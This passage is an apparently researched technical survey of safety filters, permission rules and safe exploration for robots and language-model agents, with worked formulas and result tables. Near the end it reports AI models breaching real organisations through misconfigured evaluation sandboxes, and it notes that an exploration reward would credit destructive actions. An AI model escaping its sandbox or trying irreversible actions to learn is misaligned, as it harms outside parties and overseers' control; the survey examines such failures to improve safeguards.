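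Such a proof covers only the harms that the permission rule tests for. A rule that keeps a robot arm away from people doesn't stop it from pouring coffee over a laptop. The rule's corrections can also put the system in situations that the proposer's training didn't cover, where its suggestions are worse. The rule still checks those suggestions, so the system stays within the limits, but it may never finish its task.

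The rule is harder to write if a language model proposes a new controller, such as one for Diemert and Weber's water heater, because the rule has to evaluate a whole program instead of a single action.

### Learning every action the rule accepts

A generative model wastes time if the rule rejects most of the actions it proposes. One remedy is to train the model on the rule's decisions. In *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023), Theile, Bernardini and colleagues train a network to propose actions using a feasibility model, a program that predicts whether an action would stay within the limits. The network learns from which actions the feasibility model accepts or rejects, without moving a real machine.

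With $g(s,a)=1$ for an accepted action and 0 for a rejected one, the network should generate actions with the probabilities

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{g(s,a)}{\int g(s,a')\,da'}.$$

In the target distribution, every accepted action is equally likely and rejected actions never occur. Training brings the distribution of actions the network generates closer to this target.

A robot might grasp a mug by its handle or by its rim. A network rewarded for each accepted grasp could learn to use only the handle, even when the task requires the rim. A network that averaged the two grasps might close the gripper on the empty space between them. Training the network to match the whole distribution of feasible grasps avoids both problems. In simulated grasping, the network trained this way learned to generate grasps from separate groups of feasible ones.

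The network can still suggest an action just outside the limits, so the feasibility model has to check each suggestion before the robot moves. The method makes the network more efficient at proposing actions, but safety still depends on the feasibility model being right.

### Slowing down without leaving the path

Many robot arms now learn from demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement like those in the demonstrations. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both usually generate a block of movements at once, such as the next 16.

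*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a filter for such policies. PACS computes a smooth path through the proposed movements and controls only how fast the robot follows it. At every check, it works out everywhere a person's hand could soon be, given the latest measurement, the largest possible measurement error and the hand's top speed. The robot may take its next step only if it could still brake in time afterwards without leaving the path. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

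Suppose a hand is 40 cm from the path and can move at up to 2 m/s, so it could reach the path in 0.2 seconds. The robot may take its next step if it would then need 0.15 seconds to stop, but it has to brake now if it would need 0.25 seconds.

A robot that slows down still passes through the positions in the demonstrations. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so braking doesn't give it unfamiliar input.

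In the hardware tests, a robot arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The table gives averages over these tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and policy.

| Measure | No filter | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79% | 80% |
| Time steps that broke the safety limit | 56% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without breaking it | 0% | 80% |

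Breaking the limit doesn't necessarily mean a collision. It means that the arm was moving too fast at a moment when contact was possible.

On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a control barrier function, a common type of filter that steers the robot away from people. The robot completed 43 per cent of its runs with this filter, compared with 80 per cent with PACS. It often ended up in positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and it couldn't recover. This is good evidence that how a filter corrects the robot matters, as well as whether it prevents contact.

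The guarantee covers contact with moving objects, as long as their speeds and the measurement errors stay within the assumed bounds. But PACS can't take the robot around a box that blocks its path, and the box won't move away as a person probably would.

### Practising for the filter's corrections

To get round the box, the robot has to leave its path. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, therefore kept the control barrier function and changed the demonstrations. With $h$ for the distance to the obstacle, a simple version of the filter allows an action only if

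$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, but only at 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. When a proposed action is too fast, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes, which may take the gripper sideways.

A robot trained only on direct movements hasn't learned how to continue from there. Huang and colleagues gave each policy 200 demonstrations, 50 of them direct. Depending on the policy, the other 150 were also direct, followed varied paths without an obstacle, or showed several ways around an obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, finished the task without a collision.

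| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket | Close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | No | 0% | 0% |
| Direct only | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% |
| Ways round an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policy trained only on direct movements finished 30 per cent of the sponge runs and 45 per cent of the drawer runs, but it hit the obstacle every time. The filter prevented every collision, but the policy then finished almost no runs. A second model, GR00T N1.5, also trained only on direct demonstrations, safely finished 40 per cent of its runs on each task.

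Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a short theorem. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the additional ones, and $p_{\mathbb S}$ the distribution of states the robot visits under the filter. With $\beta$ for the share of additional demonstrations and TV for the total difference between two distributions, if

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S})<\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S}),$$

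then the mixture $(1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu$ is also closer to $p_{\mathbb S}$ than $p_0$ is. This follows directly from the triangle inequality, so the assumption does most of the work. Nobody can check it beforehand, because $p_{\mathbb S}$ depends on the policy, the filter and the obstacles. Retraining the policy also changes $p_{\mathbb S}$, which the theorem treats as fixed. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

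The filter represents the gripper and the obstacle as two ellipsoids and relies on a vision model to find the obstacle. So it can't stop the robot's elbow from knocking over a glass, or protect an object that the vision model misses.

### Filters that follow written instructions

Designers usually build a filter for one kind of harm, but what counts as harm varies. For example, a robot may need to avoid a wine bottle for one user and pick it up for another. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that takes the safety constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box".

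The filter estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the limit. If $h(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$, negative after a failure, and $f(s,a)$ is the next state, then

$$V(s)=\min\left\{h(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A neural network estimates this value for each proposed action from the camera images, the robot's own position and the sentence. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and executes the one closest to the proposal among those that pass.

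Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation, with 50 scenes per task.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% |
| | Runs completed | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | Runs with a collision | 84% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks in order | Right block each time | 0% | 80% |
| | Runs completed | 0% | 52% |

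The filter responds to the sentence. In separate tests of the block-moving task with two objects, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26 per cent of runs and the permitted one in 74 per cent. With objects the filter had never seen, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so it barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

Poor vision can't be the only cause of the collisions. In the block-moving task, the robot still collided in 46 per cent of runs when the filter received the exact positions of all objects. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the filter gives no guarantee.

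They also asked eleven vision-language models to judge from images whether a robot had broken a written limit. The best of them detected 56.4 per cent of the failures, and five detected fewer than one in ten. A system loses its guarantee if it uses a model with this error rate as its permission rule, even if a simple, well-understood program proposes the actions.

### Deploying a policy only after a replay test

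A language model can also propose a rule that a business will follow for weeks. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write inventory policies, which are short programs that set how much stock to reorder. Ordering too much raises storage costs, ordering too little loses sales, and each order takes several days to arrive.

Before each update, the InvEvolve system runs every new policy on recorded demand and compares its cost with that of a reference policy that a person picks from a standard set. This comparison assumes that customers want the same goods whatever the shop has ordered. A robot's records are harder to reuse this way because a different movement would have changed what happened next.

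For each recorded stretch of demand, the saving is the cost of the reference policy minus the cost of the new one. With $\hat\mu$ for the average saving over $m$ stretches, the system may deploy the new policy only if

$$\hat\mu-B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{m}}\;\ge\;\xi.$$

Here $B$ is the largest saving or loss possible on one stretch, $N$ is the maximum number of comparisons, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. The square-root term allows for chance variation in the sample. To allow for change, the margin $\xi$ bounds how far the expected future saving can differ from the expected saving on demand like that in the records. If both allowances are large enough, the expected saving after deployment can't be negative.

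The number of comparisons matters because the language model keeps proposing policies. If a worthless policy has a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the probability that at least one of 60 independent worthless policies will look good is about 95 per cent. To prevent this, the test becomes stricter as $N$ grows.

If the system starts with five standard policies and the one it deployed last, and tries 60 new ones, $N$ is 125. With 100 stretches and $\delta$ at 0.05, the square root is about 0.41. If $B$ is €1,000, a policy that saved €500 on average has a proven saving of about €87, and it passes if $\xi$ is at most €87. With 17 stretches or fewer, the square root is at least 1, so no policy could pass.

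If several policies pass, the system deploys the one that might save the most. If none passes, it uses the reference policy. The quality of the language model affects only how often the system finds an improvement. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt produces a policy good enough to be certain of passing when the estimates are accurate, including a second test against the best policy so far. In $J$ attempts, the system finds a real improvement with probability at least

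$$1-\delta-(1-q)^J.$$

With 60 attempts and $q$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, this is about 90 per cent. If $q$ is zero, the system may never improve on the standard policies, but the safety argument is unaffected.

### What the replay test leaves open

The margin $\xi$ is the weakest point in the argument. If a rival shop closes and demand doubles, last year's records may be of little use for predicting next month's demand. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating $\xi$ from earlier changes in demand, but this can fail when the next change is larger than any before it.

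The proof also requires all the estimates to be accurate at once, even though the model writes each policy after seeing how the earlier ones did. Huang and colleagues derive this accuracy from conditions on how the replay data are sampled. A model that keeps revising its policy against the same 100 days could break these conditions by fitting chance patterns in that period.

The permitted error also adds up. With monthly updates and $\delta$ at 0.05, the safety guarantee holds for a whole year with a probability of only 40 per cent. Dividing $\delta$ by 12 restores the probability to 95 per cent. In the example, the division makes the allowance for luck only about 14 per cent larger, so it is practical for a long-running system.

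Like STRATUS's no-regression rule, the test depends on a measure someone chose. The test guarantees that the new policy's expected cost is no higher than the reference policy's. A single month can still go badly, and the new policy may be worse than the one it replaces if the old policy was better than the reference.

Huang and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters for this task and tested it on 30 synthetic cases, each with 100 days of records and 30 days of later demand. Its policy beat the best of five standard policies in 25 cases, compared with 13 for the same model before training. The 25 was the highest result during training, measured on those same 30 cases, and further training lowered the success rate from 83 to 67 per cent, so the highest result probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

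On records from real shops, it won in 20 of 30 cases, while two deep-learning methods won in 11 and 16. The average saving was 15.9 per cent in the synthetic cases and 9.2 per cent in the real ones, but these averages include only the wins. They don't show how much a losing policy cost, which matters most for safety. The experiments also used practical adjustments to $\xi$ and to the allowance for luck, so they don't test the inequality as stated here.

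In another experiment, the model improved a well-known policy that orders enough to refill the stock to a target, up to a fixed cap. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the target and the stock already held or on order, one of its new policies orders

$$\min\left(K\Delta,\;r+\alpha\Delta\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. If the gap is 30 and the cap $r$ is 10, the old policy orders 10. With $K$ at 0.7 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the new one orders 21. It therefore recovers faster when stock is very low, and it doesn't try to close a small gap all at once. Over 96 simulated settings, it was more than 2 per cent cheaper in 41 and more than 2 per cent dearer in 8. A search that only tuned the old policy's target and cap couldn't have found this rule, because it has a different form.

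### Rewarding an agent for looking around

InvEvolve's language model looks for better ways to do a known task. An agent in an unfamiliar place also has to find out what it can do there. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measure this by listing everything a good explorer should discover, such as rooms, objects and possible actions. If the list has $M$ items $c_1,\dots,c_M$ and $\tau$ is the record of the agent's exploration, its coverage is

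$$\text{ECC}(\tau)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb 1[c_i\in\tau].$$

An agent that discovers 12 items out of 40 has a coverage of 30 per cent.

In one study, language models explored three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without being given a task. Ordinary training for task success made two small models worse at exploring. Average coverage fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. In one bedroom, an agent with this training looked round once and signalled that it was finished. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, reached 89.5 per cent without special training.

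Ye and colleagues then mixed five task runs with every exploration run during training. The reward for an exploration run was its coverage. The method generated eight runs from the same start and made the model more likely to repeat those with above-average rewards. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks in the three worlds.

| Training | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
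|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agent that had learned to explore.

The reward does not depend on how dangerous an action is. An action on the list counts only after the agent has successfully performed it, and a destructive action would count as much as opening a drawer. The agent is instructed to keep track of which actions are reversible, but also to execute an action instead of assuming what it does. Learning by trial is harmless in a text game that can be restarted, but on a live server the agent would learn that a deletion is permanent only after losing the data.

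Ye and colleagues leave safety to whoever deploys the agent, and recommend permission controls, monitoring, restricted environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions. An agent like this needs these safeguards more than an ordinary one does, because its training rewards it for trying new actions.

### Should the proposer learn to stop?

One objection to relying on a separate rule is that it can't cover every harm, so the model proposing the actions has to be safe itself. Suppose a user tells an agent to give Alice Smith access to a smart lock, and the address book lists two people with that name. Granting access is permitted, so a rule that checks only the command will allow it. An agent that understands the request can notice the ambiguity and stop.

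In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents will quit when they can't act safely. They ran 12 language models through 144 simulated scenarios, involving bank accounts, medical records and other tools, in which the user's instruction left out something important. One version of the prompt allowed the agent to quit, and another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

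On a scale from 0 to 3, the strict prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Mere permission to quit raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety before | Safety with strict prompt | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

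A few added sentences produced this large gain, and the researcher who wrote them didn't know the test scenarios. But helpfulness may fall more in everyday work than it did in these tests. The scenarios were risky by design, and most models already scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so quitting could lower their scores only a little. GPT-4o's score still fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The tests also used one language model to simulate the tools and another to score the results, so no real system was at risk.

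The study gave agents instructions rather than training them to stop, so it provides little evidence about what training could achieve. Huang and colleagues' robot experiments provide more direct evidence. After practising varied paths or ways round an obstacle, their robot avoided collisions in 80 and 65 per cent of sponge runs without the filter. In unfamiliar settings, this fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the filter, it was 100 per cent in every case. Training made the robot much better at its task under the filter, but didn't reliably prevent collisions without it.

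The case for training is stronger where nobody can write down the limit, as with the two Alice Smiths. Even there, an agent that decides to stop needs a safe way to do it. If it withdraws money from one account and stops before depositing it in another, the user is worse off, so the system still needs a way to undo the withdrawal or a fallback that can finish the transfer.

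## Can a system know that it is in a safe state?

Before a system explores, stops or hands over to a fallback, it has to judge whether its state is safe. It can't do this from measurements alone. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the unknown system behaves. For example, a rover that has found firm ground in a thousand places can expect firm ground in the next one only if it assumes that the ground changes gradually. If that assumption is wrong, the rover can sink even if the reasoning in its safety proof is correct.

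### Constants that are too low

SafeMDP's certificate holds only if the Lipschitz constant $L$, its limit on the rate of change, is high enough. In the corridor with the rotten floor, a lower bound of 1.5 at state 0 certified the floor a metre away as safe because $L$ was 1. But if a leak makes the floor weaken by 2 units per metre, the value a metre away could be −0.5, meaning the floor is 50 kg too weak to carry the robot. The measurements at state 0 would be the same in both cases, so the robot would get no warning.

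Many methods based on Gaussian processes also need a bound $B$ on the function's norm, a single number that grows with the size of the function and with how sharply it varies. The interval around each estimate extends $\beta_t\sigma_t$ to either side, with

$$\beta_t=B+n_t,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the model's standard deviation and $n_t$ allows for noise in the measurements. Suppose $n_t$ is 1, $\sigma_t$ is 0.1 and the true norm is 10. The interval then has to extend 1.1 below the estimate. A designer who guesses a norm of 2.5 gets an interval that extends only 0.35 below it. If the estimate is 0.5 above the safety threshold, the action passes with the guess and fails with the correct norm.

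SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting in as few trials as possible. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often such errors lead to unsafe trials. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent.

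| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_t$ fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

With the low bound, the average failure rate was below the permitted 1 per cent. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every function, and for the worst one SafeOpt failed 13 times as often as permitted. Using a fixed factor, which is common practice, did even worse. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used some such shortcut instead of the theoretical factor.

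A generous bound prevents these failures, but it also makes the intervals so wide that the system often can't clear a single new setting.

The length scale, the distance over which the model assumes values are similar, can cause the same problem. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes an antenna, explains that a longer length scale widens the region the algorithm classifies as safe, which raises the risk of an unsafe choice. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long, they counted violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs. They report 9.43 per cent for the worst function, which can't be lower than the average, so at least one figure must be wrong, but both are far above 1 per cent.

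A model's predictions can be accurate even when its uncertainty intervals are unreliable. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), one family of models explained about 91 per cent of the variation in a test system, but their intervals covered about 34 per cent of the true values. Another model predicted less accurately, but its intervals covered 74.5 per cent. Choosing the model with the smallest error would have meant choosing one with badly overconfident intervals.

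### Estimating the bound from data

Engineers can rarely work out a norm bound from what they know about a machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as their safety relies on such a bound. Newer methods still assume one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, allows for many kinds of noise but takes the norm as known.

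Safety requires an upper limit on the function's norm, but measurements alone give only a lower one. A function can be flat at every measured point and drop steeply between two of them, so its true norm may be larger than that of the smoothest function that fits the data.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and calculate the norm of each. They discard a few of the largest norms and use the next one as the bound. As the system gathers data, the random functions vary less and the bound tightens. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm from data but had no safety proof for the whole search.

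In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. This is well within the theorem's fairly loose limits. With the settings used, the theorem guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that a run has at least an 89 per cent probability of staying safe.

In six simulated control tasks, the new method stayed safe and improved the reward. With a low guess for the norm, SafeOpt often broke the limit, for example by crashing a lunar lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The new method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

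The proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so the designer is guessing what the real function is like when choosing how to generate the random ones. The researchers generated the 200 test functions in much the same way as the random functions, so the low failure rate shows how the method performs when that guess is roughly right.

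Functions also tend to change fastest near the edge of safety. In an example from Tokmak and colleagues, a system that multiplies its distance from rest by 0.9999 at each step gradually settles, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 moves farther and farther away. A designer who had tried only factors up to 0.99 would not have seen this change.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, take measurements on ever finer grids and extrapolate the rising lower limit on the norm to where it should level off. For test functions with a known norm, their upper estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value. It was slightly below the true value once, although they report that this never happened.

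This accuracy required up to 513 measurements for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. The measurements must also be free of noise, and the system must be able to take them safely anywhere in the region. A computer can meet these conditions when it copies a slow controller, because it can calculate the controller's output for any state. But if a robot could already measure the whole corridor safely, it would not need the bound.

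Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, clears a setting $x'$ from a measurement $y$ at setting $x$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error and $h$ is the safety threshold. The Gaussian process only helps to choose the next trial, so a bad model wastes trials without making them dangerous. In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, almost always got started, and found better settings than SafeOpt did with the correct norm.

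But the researchers calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10 per cent, which no engineer could do for an unknown machine. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. That is true if measurements are the only evidence, but $L$ can also be estimated from other knowledge. A mechanic may know from a motor's design how much an extra ampere can heat it, but is unlikely to be able to estimate the norm.

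### Measures that leave out the harm

Even with correct constants, a system can miss harm that nobody measures. STRATUS's severity score, for example, wouldn't rise if a repair stopped the backups. Such harm can also add up. Suppose each repair leaves log files that fill 0.5 per cent of a disk nobody monitors. The score doesn't rise, so the system keeps every repair. After 200 repairs the disk is full and the service crashes, and undoing the last repair frees only 0.5 per cent of the disk.

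More data wouldn't reveal this error, because all the data are about severity. A longer search can make the error worse. If a system tries thousands of changes and keeps those with the best scores, it will also keep changes that improve the score by shifting the damage to something the score doesn't measure.

A safety requirement can use the right quantity and still be inadequate if its limit is too lax. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on a simplified model of an autonomous ship. One requirement is that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stay below 0.95, so a ship with a 94 per cent chance of one would pass. The researchers presumably chose this limit to make the test case workable, but a program that checks the requirement cannot detect that it is unreasonable.

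Setting a separate limit for each harm is safer than limiting one weighted total, because in a total, a reduction in one harm can hide an increase in another. Separate limits still don't cover harms that nobody listed.

### Approvals that go out of date

A correct judgement can become wrong before the system acts on it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, study systems in which a language model approves each action before execution. If 2 seconds pass between the observation and the action, and the system makes four decisions a second, the observation is eight steps old when the action starts. A quick approval doesn't help if it is based on old data.

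The researchers recorded runs in five simulators, including a network of wireless sensors, an online marketplace and a service that distributes jobs among servers. A simple program checked each proposed action against the state at the time, then against the state eight steps later. The result changed in 5.3 per cent of cases for the job service and 48.4 per cent for the sensor network.

These figures include actions that had become acceptable in the meantime, and missing those opportunities is not dangerous. In separate runs where the system executed every action that first passed the check, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of those actions would have failed it eight steps later. A step also lasts longer in some simulators than in others. In the sensor network and one other simulator, nearly half of the verdicts had changed after a single step, so a somewhat faster language model would hardly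 help there.

To catch approvals that have expired, Shraga and colleagues propose the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It tracks one number $z_t$, such as the share of messages lost in the network, which must stay below a limit $\theta$. The margin is $m_t=\theta-z_t$. The shield also keeps a running average of recent changes,

$$\text{vol}_t=0.1\,|z_t-z_{t-1}|+0.9\,\text{vol}_{t-1},$$

and estimates that an approval remains valid for

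$$\delta_t=\min\left(\delta_{\max},\;\frac{m_t}{\max(\text{vol}_t,\varepsilon)}\right)$$

steps, rounded down. The cap $\delta_{\max}$ and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevent a calm spell from producing an endless approval. If the margin is zero or negative, or the approval is older than $\delta_t$, a fallback replaces the action.

Suppose the network may lose at most 10 per cent of its messages and currently loses 4 per cent, which leaves a margin of 6 percentage points. If the loss has recently changed by an average of 0.5 points per step, the system may act on the approval for 12 steps. If the average change is 1 point, the approval expires after six steps.

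This would be a proof if the largest possible change per step, $b$, were known. The number could then move by at most $Kb$ in $K$ steps, so a margin of $Kb$ would be enough. The shield uses the recent average instead, so a sudden jump of 7 points would break the limit in the example even if the network had been stable until then. Shraga and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic, not a safety certificate.

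The table shows the share of approvals that had expired after eight steps, out of those that each rule let through.

| Rule | Sensor network | Edge-cloud computing | Marketplace | Object detection | Job service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check of age | 24.0% | 24.7% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Recent change only | 23.9% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Margin only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full shield | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.6% |

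The margin alone has the best figures, but a rule can also achieve such figures by rejecting almost everything. The researchers checked for this only in the sensor network, where the average reward fell from −960 to −1,050 with the margin-only rule and to −1,200 with a fixed age limit, but stayed at −960 with the full shield. That is a good result for one simulator, but it may not carry over to the others.

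In these tests, the simple checking program also gave the approvals, so the results include no errors by a language model. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models gave the approvals and the shield was not used. Between 11.5 and 36.8 per cent of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later, though some of these were probably unacceptable from the start. Nobody has yet tested the shield together with a language model.

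SafeMDP's certificates never expire, so if a leak weakened a stretch of floor that had been certified, SafeMDP would still classify it as safe based on the old measurement. PACS, the filter for robot arms, handles change better because it repeats its check as the robot moves.

### Conditions nobody designed for

Engineers build and test a system for a range of conditions called its operational design domain. Outside that range, the test results may no longer apply. Vázquez and colleagues try to extend the system's guarantees to conditions outside the range while the system runs.

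The SAVE method divides the ship's surroundings into situations. In the paper's example, each situation combines the number of nearby vessels of each of two types (none, low or high) with the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 18 situations. Tests before deployment give the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a failure, and a program uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a failure is from each situation. If the result exceeds the permitted probability, the difference is the situation's criticality score.

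During operation, SAVE updates the probabilities with what the ship observes. If the current situation then breaks a requirement, SAVE finds the situation with the worst score and treats it as a barrier the ship may not pass. It then recalculates, and repeats these steps until the requirements hold or it reaches a set number of barriers.

The researchers tested 20 variants in which random changes to the probabilities, representing events such as a faster vessel, caused the ship to violate at least one requirement with its original controller. SAVE met the requirements in 14 of them.

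This success means little for a real ship because the limits were lax. In several variants, the worst situation had a near-collision probability above 99.9 per cent, and SAVE only had to bring the ship's risk below 95 per cent. The barriers also depend on the ship being able to stop safely when it reaches one. In the model, stopping only requires changing one number, but Vázquez and colleagues leave building the emergency manoeuvre to future work.

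SAVE can adjust to familiar situations that become more frequent or more dangerous, but it monitors only failures that people identified in advance and describes the world only in terms they chose. A drifting container is neither type of vessel, so the ship might classify open water as safe while heading straight for the container. The researchers acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect that it has left the range of conditions it was designed for.

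### Isolation that wasn't there

An agent can experiment freely in a sandbox and undo its actions only if the sandbox is closed off from outside systems. According to a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If operators are wrong about which systems an agent's trials affect, nobody can count on those trials being harmless.

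An operator can test isolation before the agent starts by sending requests from inside the sandbox to an outside server the operator owns and checking that they fail. The operator has to repeat the test after every configuration change, because a new setting can open a route that was previously closed.

### Why explicit assumptions are still worth having

Researchers who build these methods still think certificates can be useful despite such failures. Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest only on assumptions that users can interpret and relate to what they know about their machine. Users can then decide which assumptions to trust.

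A system can also detect that an explicit assumption is false. Suppose the corridor robot assumes that $L$ is 1 and that its measurements are off by at most 0.05. Two measurements a metre apart can then differ by at most 1.1. If they are 1.5 and 0.2, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the robot can stop relying on its certificates. An engineer's judgement that the floor is sound can't be checked this way, because it includes no figure that a measurement could contradict.

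Shraga and colleagues similarly recommend that each approval come with a record of the state and action it was for, the time of the observation, an expiry rule and a fallback that suits the system. Operators can then monitor how old each approval is when the system uses it, how much margin is left and how often the fallback takes over.

This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but monitoring may detect an error too late. The robot could learn that $L$ was too low by falling through the floor. It therefore matters how much designers can test beforehand:

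| Assumption | Test before deployment | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the rate of change | Measure changes on a test rig or inside the known safe area | A steeper change elsewhere |
| Calibrated model | Count how often its intervals contain records withheld from training | Conditions without records |
| Lifetime of approvals | Measure delays and replay recorded runs | Sudden changes and unusually long delays |
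| Severity measure | Cause known kinds of damage in a test copy and see if the score rises | Damage nobody thought of |
| Design range | Run situations from outside it in simulation | Situations the simulator can't represent |
| Isolation | Try every known route out of the sandbox | Unknown routes and later changes |

The table omits the norm bound because it has no reliable test outside special cases like the copied controller. The other tests work best for actions that somebody has already tried, since an untried action has no records to withhold from training.

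## How much can be learned without leaving safe states?

A system that never leaves safe states may stop learning long before finding everything it could safely do. SafeMDP's completeness result covers only what the system can certify starting from the states it initially knows are safe. SOOPER may find only the best policy that always leaves enough budget for its fallback, and an agent that learns only from a mentor's answers ends up about as good as the mentor. None of these results shows how many useful capabilities the system would miss.

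A system may be unable to learn a capability because it doesn't know enough about some safe states to tell that they are safe, or because it would have to pass through unsafe states to reach another safe region. Other capabilities, such as how hard a car can brake before its wheels lock, can be observed only close to the system's limits.

### A better model makes more room

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far a system can safely explore when its main obstacle is lack of knowledge. Their system has a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs from which it can stay within the limits forever. It can safely try every pair in the zone, and the results make its model of the world more accurate. With a better model, the system can identify more pairs as safe, which enlarges the zone and provides more data.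 This continues until neither the zone nor the model can improve further, a point Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

The model $\hat f(s,a)$ is a list of all the states to which action $a$ might lead from state $s$. Nothing is random, so one entry on each list is the true result. A zone $Z$ is feasible if all its states satisfy the limits and

$$\hat f(s,a)\subseteq\{s':(s',a')\in Z\text{ for some }a'\}\quad\text{for every }(s,a)\in Z.$$

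Wherever an action might lead, the zone must therefore still contain an action to take next.

The algorithm, SEE, repeats two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. The system tries every pair in that zone. The algorithm replaces each of their lists with the observed result, then removes results from the other lists if they no longer fit.

The second step relies on a constant $L$ that limits how much the result can change from one state-action pair to another, much like the constants in Bıyık and colleagues' method. Suppose a robot on a track can safely stand anywhere up to the 5 m mark, and it has learned that a certain push takes it from 3 m to 4 m. For the same push from 4 m, the model includes 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 m as possible results. The robot may not try it, because some of these are past the 5 m mark. The two starting points are 1 m apart, so if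 $L$ is 1.5, the new result must be within 1.5 m of the old one, which was 4 m. That leaves only 3, 4 and 5 m, so the push is allowed. If $L$ is 2, 6 m is still possible and the push stays forbidden.

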